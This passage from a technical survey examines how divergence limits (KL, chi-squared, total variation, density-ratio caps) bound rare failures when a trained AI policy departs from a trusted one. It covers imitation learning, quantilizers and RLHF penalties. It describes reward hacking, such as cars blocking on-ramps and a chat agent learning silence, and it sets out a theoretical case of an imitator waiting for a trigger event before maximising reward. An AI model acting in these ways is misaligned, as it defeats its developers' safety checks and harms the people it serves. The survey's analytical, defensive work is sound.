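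Let K be the sum of the per-step KL divergences along one history. The guarantee assumes that, for every candidate student, the average of K² over that student's histories is at most B times the average of K. Roughly, histories where K is much larger than B must contribute little to the average of K. This holds if the divergence at each step is at most g nats, with B equal to the larger of Tg and 1. It also holds under the earlier cap of e^b on the density ratio of whole histories, with B = 4(b + 1). In both cases B may grow with the number of steps, so the guarantee can still depend on length even though T doesn't appear in the formula.

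Histories written by the teacher are enough, even though KL(Q‖P) is an average over the student's histories. The method caps each history's K at 1 before averaging. The capped averages over the teacher's and student's histories agree to within a constant factor, because the student and teacher can reach very different situations only after K has built up. Removing the cap introduces the factor B.

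Several common training methods can fail because they use the student's own histories. Suppose a bad student often enters a situation that a good student almost never enters, and the good student would do badly there. The good student then scores worse than the bad one on the bad student's histories, so training keeps the bad one. Liu and colleagues construct an example where this happens with constant probability, even after many rounds of training. Their remedy gives less weight to situations that the student being evaluated would rarely reach.

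Some methods use only the teacher's probability for the action actually taken. With histories generated by the teacher, these methods can still have a comparable guarantee under the ratio cap, with b in place of B. With histories generated by the student, they may need many more episodes, by a factor that can be as large as the number of actions (up to logarithms), because the teacher's preferred actions may never appear in those histories. All of these results are theorems with unspecified constants, and Liu and colleagues leave tests of practical versions to future work.

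### An imitator that asks for help

All of these methods learn from many separate histories, each with a fresh start. Cohen and colleagues remove that assumption. Their imitator learns while acting, in a single history that never restarts. Such an imitator could also serve as the trusted policy in reinforcement learning.

The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step, it ranks the models by weight and shortlists each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and those ranked above it. (This α is not the Rényi order.) It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any shortlisted model assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability θ the imitator asks the demonstrator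 to choose.

Suppose the shortlist has two models. One gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator takes the first action with probability 0.6, takes the second with probability 0.3, and asks for help with probability 0.1. If any shortlisted model gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action unaided.

As long as the true model is on the shortlist, the imitator's own probability for an action is at most the demonstrator's. Requests for help add at most θ times the demonstrator's probability, so each action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as under the demonstrator. For example, if the first model above is the true one, the second action has a total probability of 0.33, which is 1.1 times the demonstrator's 0.3. The method itself enforces this cap on the density ratio, and the cap tightens as requests for help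 become less likely.

Let w be the true model's prior weight and k the number of actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, and that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

s = k(24/w + 12)/α³.

Requests for help may never stop, but they become rarer.

Their Theorem 4 bounds KL(Q‖P), the KL divergence of the imitator's history from the demonstrator's, given that the true model stays on the shortlist. This direction of KL bounds rare failures. The KL at each step is at most ln(1 + θ), which is at most θ, so by the chain rule the total is at most about the expected sum of θ over the imitator's histories. If the sum of θ³ is at most s, the sum of θ is largest when θ is spread evenly over the t steps, which gives s^(1/3) t^(2/3). The full theorem adds small corrections for the chance that the true model drops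 off the shortlist. Eight times as many steps make the bound only about four times as large, so the average divergence per step goes to zero as t grows.

Theorem 5 deals with events that the demonstrator makes unlikely. Let q₀ be the chance that such an event happens while the true model stays on the shortlist. The difficulty is that bad histories may be exactly those in which the imitator was most uncertain. Averaged over the bad histories alone, the sum of θ³ could be as large as s/q₀. The same spreading argument then limits how much likelier than p the event can become:

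q₀ ≤ p × exp((t²s/q₀)^(1/3)).

Theorem 5 gives an explicit bound on q₀ from this. If p = 0, then q₀ = 0. For extremely small p, doubling ln(1/p) cuts the bound to about an eighth of its value, compared with about half under an ordinary KL limit.

The bound on q₀ excludes histories in which the true model drops off the shortlist, so the full failure probability is at most that bound plus α/w. A more careful demonstrator doesn't reduce the α/w term. Lowering α does, but it also increases s, which grows with the cube of 1/α.

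The bounds are also extremely loose. With two actions and generous values of w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, Theorem 4 gives a limit of about 812,000 nats for 1,000 steps, although a cap of 2 on each step's density ratio already limits the total to roughly 700. Theorem 4 gives the tighter limit only after more than a trillion steps. Theorem 5 gives a bound below 1 only if p is under about e^(−796,000). At practical lengths, the theorems support the method's design more than any particular failure rate.

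In a toy test, the method did far better than the theorems guarantee. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who chooses four features of a restaurant, such as whether it has a Michelin star, for three fussy clients. A client quits once the recommendations clearly don't follow the right pattern. The imitator had about half a million models of the agent and used α = 10⁻¹⁴. After 1,000 steps of one run, the probabilities that shortlisted models assigned to one combination of features ranged from 0.11 to 0.44, so the imitator used the lowest, 0.11.

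Over 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average across 20 runs, and no client quit. Only three in eight steps involved a client's request, so the imitator needed help with about 4% of requests. With equal prior weights, the theorem would only bound the sum of θ³ by about 2 × 10⁵⁰. But the list included the true model by design, and the agent's choices depended only on which client was asking.

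According to Cohen and colleagues, the main weaknesses of their method are that the true model must be on the list and that α must be chosen well, which requires an estimate of w. They suggest starting with a run of consecutive demonstrations and using the updated weights as the new prior. This works well if many wrong models make bad predictions early on, but poorly if each wrong model differs from the demonstrator at only one step and that step is different for each model, because each demonstration then rules out only one model.

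## Limiting how far a trained policy departs from a trusted one

After training a model to imitate human text, developers usually train it further to earn reward, and they want it to keep the good habits it learned from that text. P is now the distribution of the trusted policy's outputs, and Q is that of the trained policy. Developers can measure and limit the divergence between them, but Q is now the result of optimisation, which shifts probability toward the outputs with the highest reward. If the reward model overrates some failures, optimisation uses the allowed divergence to make those failures more likely.

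### The KL penalty

With the usual penalty, reinforcement learning from human feedback maximises

average reward under Q − β KL(Q‖P),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why the penalty is there. Without it, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring answer and never anything else, and real models trained this way become repetitive and less fluent. With it, the best policy is

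Q(x) = P(x) e^(R(x)/β)/Z,

where R(x) is the reward for answer x and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, with P as the prior and the reward as evidence. It is also the worst-case distribution under a KL bound on average loss, with reward in place of loss. So if the reward model scores failures highest, a perfectly optimised policy is the worst one that its KL divergence allows.

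Suppose every failing answer scores one point more than every other answer, and the trusted policy fails with probability p = 10⁻⁶. Training then multiplies the odds of failure by e^(1/β). With β = 0.1, the trained policy's failure probability q is 2.2%, at a KL divergence of 0.19 nats. With β = 0.05, q is 99.8%.

Fixing β therefore does not cap the KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues saw this in their experiments for *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Once their agent found a strategy with enough reward, the penalty became negligible, and increasing the penalty enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning anything. They switched to a policy that by construction keeps its KL divergence below a chosen limit. The best policy under such a constraint has the same exponential form, with β determined by the limit.

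### Best-of-n sampling

Developers can also optimise without further training, by sampling n answers from the trusted policy and keeping the one with the highest reward. If no two answers tie, we can work out every divergence exactly. An answer that scores higher than a share u of the trusted policy's answers is kept if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, so its density ratio is nuⁿ⁻¹. For n = 4, the ratio rises from 0 for the worst answers to 4 for the best.

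*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives formulas for most of the measures. For each measure, the last column of the table shows the largest q possible if we knew only that measure's value and p = 10⁻⁶.

| Measure | Formula | Value for n = 4 | Largest q it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(P‖Q) | n − 1 − ln n | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| Total variation | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.47 | 0.47 |
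| Squared Hellinger distance | (√n − 1)²/(n + 1) | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| KL(Q‖P) | ln n − (n − 1)/n | 0.64 | 0.063 |
| Chi-squared divergence | (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) | 1.29 | 0.0011 |
| Maximum density ratio | n | 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |

If the reward model scores every failure above every success, q is 1 − (1 − p)⁴, which almost exactly matches the last row. The KL divergence alone would allow a failure rate about 16,000 times as high.

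The cap on the density ratio doesn't depend on the reward model. An answer can be selected only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its probability under P. The cap still holds when answers tie, but the other formulas then become upper limits. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the KL formula with exact values and finds only a small gap when n is small relative to the number of possible answers.

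Best-of-4 gives up little reward compared with the best policy at the same KL divergence. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-4 raises the average by 1.03. Mroueh proves that no policy with the same KL divergence can raise it by more than √(2 × 0.636), or 1.13. The policy that reaches this limit shifts the whole distribution of rewards upwards, and its density ratio has no cap. If the failures are the top-scoring millionth of answers, they become about 144 times as common under that policy and four times as common under best-of-4.

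The cap is much weaker when an agent uses best-of-4 separately for each action. Over ten actions, the ratios can multiply to 4¹⁰, or about a million, so failures that used to occur in one history in a million could occur in nearly all of them.

### Quantilizers

Best-of-n is closely related to the quantilizer, an older proposal by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction f. Actions in that fraction become 1/f times as likely, and the rest are never picked. For any cost function that is never negative, the expected cost is therefore at most 1/f times what it is under the trusted distribution, or 10 times for a quantilizer that uses the top 10%.

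One could draw 400 answers and pick one at random from the best 100. By the same argument as before, the density ratio then never exceeds 4. Best-of-4 is the smallest version of this procedure, and the larger version gives a higher average reward under the same limit. If rewards are normally distributed, the top quarter averages 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.03 for best-of-4.

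Taylor proves that no policy with the same ratio cap can have higher expected utility than the quantilizer, for the same reason that CVaR is the worst average loss under a ratio cap.

If a failure has a one-in-a-million probability under the trusted policy, the 10% quantilizer limits that probability to one in 100,000. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the trusted policy is 2.3 nats, but a KL bound of 2.3 nats would allow the same failure with a probability of 20%.

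MIRI's summary also addresses the objection that an AI system aiming for "good enough" results might build a ruthless maximiser, since that may be a good enough plan. If building one is rare in the trusted distribution, a quantilizer will rarely do it. But this answer is only as good as the trusted distribution, and Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where the caps multiply across rounds.

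*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) divides performance into the reward that the designer wrote down and a hidden part that the designer left out. If the hidden part is never positive and lowers the demonstrators' performance by k on average, it lowers the quantilizer's average performance by at most k/f. This bound can fail if the hidden part can also be positive. Suppose half of the demonstrators' actions have a hidden gain of 1,000 and the other half a hidden loss of 1,000. The average is zero, but a quantilizer that picks only from the second half loses 1,000. When hidden gains and losses can both be unlimited, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

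Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games with deliberately flawed rewards. They outperformed a pure optimiser in all three, but substantially outperformed plain imitation only in Hopper, a walking task, and only when the quantilizer imitated the top 1% of demonstrations. In the other two games they did somewhat worse than plain imitation. Carey trained neural networks to copy the best demonstrations, so the cap held for the distribution they were copying but not necessarily for the networks.

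It is still unclear whether important real tasks meet the conditions. *When to use quantilization*, an informal account of the same theory, leaves the question to experiments. It also warns against the shortcut of adding a bonus for actions that the demonstrators often take. An agent that maximises reward plus such a bonus tends to settle on a single action, and its density ratio can be enormous. The KL penalty avoids this because it also favours a spread of actions.

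### When optimising an imperfect reward still helps

We can't tell from a cap on failures whether optimisation improves anything. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) ask when a policy that raises a proxy (an imperfect reward) also raises the true reward. They assume that the two rewards have a positive correlation ρ over the states and actions that a base policy visits.

Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a traffic simulator with a few autonomous cars among human drivers. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is short commutes, and the two are correlated under ordinary driving. When the researchers trained the cars on speed alone, the cars blocked the on-ramps. Highway traffic moved fast, but drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. The researchers call it reward hacking when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy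 did.

Let m be the gain in average proxy reward and g the gain in average true reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Their Theorem 5.1 says that

g ≥ (m − √((1 − ρ²)χ²))/ρ,

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's.

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The difference between the proxy and ρ times the true reward then has variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz step used earlier for average loss, its average can rise by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²). The actual rise is m − ρg, and rearranging gives the theorem.

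For best-of-4 with a normally distributed proxy, m is 1.03 and χ² is 1.29, so the theorem guarantees an improvement in true reward if ρ is above 0.42. For best-of-100, m is 2.51 and χ² is 49, so ρ has to be above 0.93. As n increases, the penalty term grows roughly as √n and the proxy gain grows much more slowly, so any fixed correlation below 1 eventually becomes too low for the guarantee. This fits the experiments by Gao and colleagues that Mroueh describes, in which optimizing a proxy too far lowered a more reliable reward.

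Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, find the exact worst case over all true rewards with correlation ρ:

g ≥ ρm − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − m²).

For best-of-4 with ρ = 0.8, the exact bound guarantees a gain of 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.44 from the older bound in Theorem 5.1. But both bounds become positive at the same point, so they certify the same policies.

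The correlation ρ is hard to estimate. The assistant described earlier had a loss of 0, 1, 10 or, on 0.01% of requests, 1,000. Suppose a proxy is exactly right on the other 99.99% of requests but scores the worst outcome as 10. Its correlation with the true loss is only 0.20, because nearly all the variance in the true loss comes from that one outcome. A sample of 1,000 requests would usually miss it, and the measured correlation would then be 1. The theorem would still be correct, but a developer relying on that sample would apply it with the wrong ρ.

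### Visited states and single actions

Theorem 5.1 uses the occupancy measure, the share of time a policy spends in each state taking each action. The usual penalty compares only the choice of action in each state, so it can miss a large change in the states a policy reaches. In a simulation of blood glucose control, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy on a proxy that rewarded saving money on insulin. The policy gave only slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy, but the small differences accumulated and the patients' glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

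A simpler example has a safe state that a policy can leave but never re-enter. The trusted policy leaves with probability 0.001 at each step and the trained one with probability 0.002. The KL divergence between their choices is only 0.0004 nats per step. Over 1,000 steps, the trusted policy spends an average of 63% of its time in the safe state, compared with 43% for the trained one.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on the average divergence between action choices can rule out reward hacking in every environment. Their result covers every f-divergence and any increasing function of it. It is consistent with the chain rule, because the chain rule adds the KL divergence over steps instead of averaging it. In the example, the total is 0.17 nats, which is large enough to notice. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, but they differ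 for agents that act in an environment over many steps.

The researchers tested the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. In the language-model task, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomato gridworld |
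|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| States, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | n/a | 7.07 |
| States, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | n/a | 9.07 |
| States and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | n/a | 6.86 |
| States and actions, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | n/a | 9.17 |
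| Base policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |

Any of these penalties was far better than none. Penalising visited states instead of actions usually mattered more than replacing KL with chi-squared. In the glucose task, the first change improved the KL result from −73.4 to −48.9, and the second added another 1.3. Chi-squared had a clear advantage in the gridworld, but KL did slightly better in the pandemic task when the penalty covered states alone. In the language-model task, the difference between them was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. These results are good evidence for penalising visited states in long tasks, and weaker evidence for choosing chi-squared over KL.

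Occupancy is also harder to measure. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and use its output to estimate the density ratio. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that the original method trained this network too little, and the resulting policies still visited states that the base policy never reached. More training reduced the problem, and in two environments they detected no such visits, but they caution that the network may have failed to detect them.

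Measuring shares of time has a further drawback for rare disasters. Suppose an irreversible mistake takes one step of a 1,000-step history and occurs in one history in a million under the base policy. Its share of time is 10⁻⁹. A chi-squared limit of 1.29 on occupancy lets that share rise to 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, so the mistake could occur in 3.6% of histories. The same limit on whole histories would keep the mistake to about 0.11% of them.

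Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the theorem on heavy-tailed rewards, has raised a more general objection to chi-squared limits. They keep the new policy close to what the base policy could already do, so they are probably useful only if the base policy is capable. If the base policy solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, a chi-squared limit of 1.29 allows at most a 0.11% success rate. Reaching 50% takes a chi-squared divergence of about 250,000, and a limit that loose would also let a one-in-a-million failure reach 50%. The divergence depends only on the probabilities, so only the reward distinguishes rare successes from rare failures. The objection also applies to KL, where a limit of 6.2 nats would allow either increase.

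### When the trusted policy is itself an imitation

So far, P has been a policy that developers trust. In language-model training, P is instead a model that imitates people, and Cohen and colleagues argue that this weakens the KL limit considerably. A well-trained imitation has a small KL(trusted‖imitation), and the limit during reinforcement learning applies to KL(new‖imitation). Together, these don't bound KL(new‖trusted), because KL doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

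Suppose people never take a certain action, and a policy trained to imitate them takes it once in 1,000 cases but otherwise matches them. Then KL(people ‖ imitation) is only 0.001 nats. A new policy that copies the imitation exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the imitation and an infinite one from the people. If the new policy's divergence from the imitation may be as large as 7 nats, it could take the action every time.

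Their main theorem explains why a good imitation would give such actions any probability. It concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable model of the demonstrators and gives shorter programs more weight. Any of these models can be altered by adding an instruction to start maximising reward once a certain event first happens. Until then, the altered model makes the same predictions as the original, so no amount of data can separate them. If the instruction takes Δ bits, the altered models together keep at least about 2^(−Δ) of the weight.

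A new policy can wait for the event and then follow the instruction. If the instruction is Δ bits long, the imitator gives each resulting history at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the new policy does, so the KL divergence is at most Δ ln 2 nats. A 20-bit instruction would give a bound of 13.9 nats. A real instruction would need many more bits, but the bound doesn't grow with the length of the agent's life, so over a long life, a KL budget that seems tiny per step can be enough for permanent misbehaviour.

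More training data makes little difference. It rules out triggers that have already occurred, so the instruction needs a more complicated one, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

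The theorem describes an algorithm that nobody can run, and it matters for safety only if near-maximal reward is dangerous. To test whether something similar happens in practice, the researchers trained an agent on top of Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a conversation and was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. Each episode lasted 256 tokens and had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

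With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, because further silence was likely under Mixtral once the conversation had become silent. With 10 nats, the agent moved toward the same behavior with moderate success. A 10-nat budget corresponds to one conversation in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence.

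GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, preferred the original model's transcripts to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were at least as frequent, although the KL divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should track total KL divergence, which the bounds on long sequences also require. The experiment included only a few runs with one model, and silence is a mild failure. It also didn't test whether an agent would wait for a new event before misbehaving.

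The proposed remedy is to replace the ordinary imitator P with the one that asks for help. Because that imitator is cautious in the way described earlier, limiting KL divergence from it is, with high probability, at least as strict as limiting KL divergence from the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for large language models.

### KL against total variation and chi-squared

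Cohen and colleagues show how a KL limit can fail, but they still prefer KL to total variation. They prove that if a policy maximises reward under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise reward. This holds even when P is a perfect copy of the trusted policy. Optimisation moves the whole allowed share of probability from less rewarding behaviour to the most rewarding behaviour, even if the trusted policy would never behave that way. With a limit of 0.1, the agent can pursue maximal reward by any means in a tenth of its histories. A finite KL divergence from P at least rules out actions that have zero probability under P.

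Laidlaw and colleagues' argument for replacing KL with chi-squared supports the same conclusion as the argument above, although the two seem to conflict. The table shows approximately how much each measure increases when a policy moves one percentage point of probability onto behaviour that used to be very rare.

| How much more common the behaviour becomes | Total variation | KL(Q‖P) | Chi-squared |
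|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.009 | 0.023 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 times | 0.01 | 0.069 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.01 | 0.14 | 10,000 |

Total variation is nearly the same in every row, while KL rises with the logarithm of the ratio and chi-squared with the ratio itself. Cohen and colleagues reject total variation because it is too lenient towards behaviour that the trusted policy avoids, and Laidlaw and colleagues object to KL for the same reason. One can accept both objections and rank chi-squared above KL and KL above total variation.

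The two papers differ more in what they assume. Laidlaw and colleagues start from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, while Cohen and colleagues ask where that policy came from. If an imitation takes a forbidden action once in a million cases, a chi-squared limit of 1.29 keeps the new policy's probability of taking it to at most 0.11%, while a KL limit of 0.64 nats allows 6.3%. But chi-squared, like KL, doesn't obey the triangle inequality, and the new policy's divergence from the people being imitated, who never take the action, is still infinite. A stricter measure and a more cautious imitation solve separate problems, and a developer could use both.

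### Other penalties in language-model training

Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi penalties, and several other groups have also looked for something better than the standard KL penalty. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposed a chi-squared penalty for learning from human preferences, in work that Laidlaw and colleagues describe as primarily theoretical. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) extends the theory to a family of penalties that includes both directions of KL and total variation. However, a penalty with good learning guarantees may still be a poor limit on rare failures.

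Liu, Sun and Zheng included a language-model task in their tests, with a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one as the true reward. Training against their exact worst case gave a better worst-case reward than the earlier chi-squared method. It also beat an ensemble of reward models, which improved only slightly on the base policy. No principled way to set ρ exists, so they assumed the value that gave the best worst-case result.

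*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers that are unusual in the reward model's internal representation, instead of measuring the distance between outputs. This leaves the policy more freedom than a KL penalty on every token, but the freedom is a risk for a guarantee. If the representation maps a failure and a harmless answer to the same point, the policy can swap one for the other without increasing the penalty. This is another case of the data-processing property, since mapping answers to a representation can shrink the divergence between two policies but never increase it.

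*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead steers training towards regions where small changes to the model's parameters have little effect on the objective, because reward models tend to be more accurate there. This method did better than a KL penalty in several experiments, including preference training and mathematics problems. It may well be a better way to train useful models, but it gives no number to use in a bound on q.

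The same paper found that resetting the reference to a more recent version of the policy also led to more accurate rewards. But each reset lets the policy move by a full KL budget again. If the trusted policy's failure rate is p = 10⁻⁶, a single budget of 0.2 nats allows a failure rate of up to 2.2%. Two budgets of 0.1 nats with a reset in between allow up to 8.7%, because the second budget is measured from a policy that may already fail more often.

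Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm, constantly resets its reference, comparing each new policy with the one that generated the latest batch of answers. It stops pushing a token's probability further once the density ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Total variation is half the average of |ratio − 1|, and *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) interprets PPO's rule as a limit on a noisy estimate of it, based on a single sampled token. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) also criticises this estimate as noisy and links the noise to updates that stop too early.

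Newer methods limit updates using the divergence itself. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) builds on DPPO, a method that blocks updates according to total variation or an approximate KL divergence. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) replaces the hard cut-off with a smooth penalty. Total variation is a sensible choice because the aim is to keep each update stable, and one very rare token hardly affects stability.

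A rare failure can become much more common while the policy stays within such a limit. Suppose a harmful token has probability 10⁻⁶ at some position, and each of four updates makes it ten times as likely. Each update moves the policy by at most 0.009 in total variation at that position. After the fourth, the token's probability is 1%, but the updated policy's KL divergence from the original at that position is only 0.08 nats.

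## Checking whether an assumed bound holds

Every bound so far assumes a limit on some divergence, and developers have to show that the limit holds. They can do this for the divergence between two policies because they can read the token probabilities of both. They have only samples for estimating the divergence between test requests and real ones, so they can show that a limit fails but almost never that it holds.

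### Two policies with known probabilities

To estimate KL(Q‖P) between a trained policy Q and a trusted policy P, developers sample texts from Q, compute log(Q(x)/P(x)) for each and take the average. This estimate is unbiased, but Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that it varies a lot from one set of samples to another and can be negative, although KL divergence never is.

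The estimate is usually too low when rare outputs carry most of the divergence. In the earlier example, a modified model gives one fixed 200-token string in a thousandth of its answers, while its base model gives that string a probability of e^(−1000), so the KL divergence is about 1 nat. A sample of 500 answers misses the string 61% of the time, and the estimate is then −0.001 nats. If the string turns up once, the estimate is about 2 nats. The errors average out over many repetitions, but a developer who runs the check once will probably see a divergence close to zero.

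Amini and colleagues prove that summing the exact KL divergence at each position of a sampled text, instead of the log-ratio of the sampled token, never increases the estimate's variance and needs no extra computation. If a harmful token has probability 10⁻³ under Q and 10⁻⁹ under P at some position, it adds 0.014 nats to the divergence. Sampling that position picks the token once in a thousand tries on average, while the exact sum always includes it. The method does little for the 200-token string, because nearly all of that divergence arises after the string has begun, and most samples never begin it.

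Chi-squared is even harder to estimate because it averages the ratio itself rather than its logarithm. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the logarithm reduces the influence of rare, large ratios, and that chi-squared can exceed KL by any amount. When the failure rate rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, chi-squared is 0.998. A sample of 500 outputs from Q gives an estimate of −0.001 if it contains no failures and 2.0 if it contains one. A developer who wants a chi-squared limit or a ratio cap would do better to build it into the sampling method, as best-of-n does, than to estimate it afterwards.

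The KL divergence also determines whether old test outputs can replace new ones. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) show in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, in a fairly general setting, estimating an average under Q by reweighting outputs from P takes about e^KL(Q‖P) samples, and that far fewer are not enough. That is about 22,000 samples at 10 nats and 485 million at 20 nats.

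### Lower bounds from samples

Nobody has the probabilities for user requests, but a classifier can learn to separate test requests from live ones, and its accuracy gives a lower bound on total variation. Ke and colleagues describe a version that works for every f-divergence. It searches for a function of the data whose averages in the two samples differ as much as possible, on a scale that depends on the divergence. For KL, one such bound is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality:

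KL(Q‖P) ≥ E_Q[f] − ln E_P[e^f].

This lower bound on KL divergence is the earlier bound on average loss, rearranged, with f in place of ℓ/λ. Apart from sampling error, any f gives a valid lower bound, provided developers evaluate it on data they did not use to choose it. In the CLINC data, setting f to 1 for out-of-scope requests and 0 for the rest gives 0.080 nats, and the best function of scope alone gives 0.083. Both values exceed 0.05 nats, so a developer who had assumed that limit for such a shift would have to abandon it.

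McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that no method valid for all distributions can give a high-confidence lower bound on KL(Q‖P) above ln n from n samples of P. A mixture P′ that draws from Q with probability 1/n and from P otherwise shows why. Since P′(x) is at least Q(x)/n, KL(Q‖P′) is at most ln n. At least a quarter of the time, n samples from P′ include none drawn from Q, so they look just like samples from P. A method that gave a bound above ln n for P would therefore too often give one for P′, where it is false.

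With 100,000 test requests, the ceiling is 11.5 nats, even if the true divergence is infinite. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives the same ceiling when both distributions are known only through samples. The ceiling rarely matters in a safety argument, because a divergence budget that large would guarantee almost nothing.

A drop in a model's log loss on live data is not evidence that the divergence is small. Wang and Yang (2026), in *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training*, construct an example in which a fixed policy moves to new conditions. Its KL divergence from the expert it imitates rises by 0.042 nats, but its log loss falls by 0.065 nats because the expert's actions become easier to predict.

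### Why samples cannot confirm a limit

If developers collect 100,000 live requests, and one live request in a million comes from a source they have never seen, the chance that their sample contains no requests from that source is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 90%. A deployment of a billion requests would contain about a thousand of them.

If a source sends one in a million live requests, a sample that misses it looks the same whatever the source sends, but the KL divergence of live requests Q from test requests P could be almost anything. If the source's requests are as likely under P as under Q, the source adds nothing to KL(Q‖P). If it always sends the same 100,000-token document, and that document has a surprisal of 5 nats per token under P, it adds about 0.5 nats. If P can never produce its requests, KL(Q‖P) is infinite. Developers would need three million live requests for a 95% chance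 of seeing one from this source, and another source could be ten times rarer.

Cases that are rare in testing also make KL divergence hard to estimate. Bu, Zou and colleagues prove in *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) that the worst-case error of any sample-based estimate is infinite, even with only two outcomes. Suppose half of all live requests are of a kind that never appeared in 100,000 tests. The test distribution might produce that kind once in a million requests, which makes KL(Q‖P) 6.2 nats, or once in 10¹⁰⁰, which makes it 114 nats, and the tests are consistent with both. Bu and colleagues show that a known cap on the density ratio makes estimation possible, but a developer who can defend such a cap has little need of the KL estimate.

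Total variation is no easier to check for continuous data, even though a source with weight 10⁻⁶ changes it by at most 10⁻⁶. *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (Hore and Barber, 2026) proves that any 95% upper confidence bound that needs no assumptions must equal 1 at least 95% of the time, even when P and Q are identical. Two samples of continuous data share no values, so nobody can rule out that P and Q are disjoint.

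Text is discrete, but there are so many possible texts that the result is much the same. According to results that Hore and Barber cite, when there are K possible outcomes, it can take about K^(2/3) samples to tell whether two distributions are identical or a fixed distance apart. For answers of 100 tokens, of which there are 10⁴⁷⁰, that is about 10³¹³ samples.

Hore and Barber add the same kind of random noise to both samples, which makes it possible to bound the total variation between the noisy versions from the samples. For the faulty thermometer that reads 0.01 degrees too high, the total variation falls from 1 to at most 0.004 when normal noise with a standard deviation of one degree is added to every reading. The lower figure applies to a controller only if the controller also acts on the noisy readings, and the method can lose power when the data have many dimensions.

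Estimating the density ratio with a trained network still requires assumptions. Enabe and Provasi's certificate for their reweighted losses assumes that each input's correct answer stays the same when the distribution shifts. In their tests on real data, one version of the certificate had lower coverage than promised, and its performance on each split varied with how far the labels had shifted.

If developers can recognise failures in live traffic, they can measure the live failure rate q directly instead of estimating the divergence. If a random sample of 100,000 live requests contains no failures, then q ≤ 3 × 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence, without any assumption about P. This bound may not hold for next month's traffic, and developers can't wait for live data when the failure is a catastrophe that must never happen even once.

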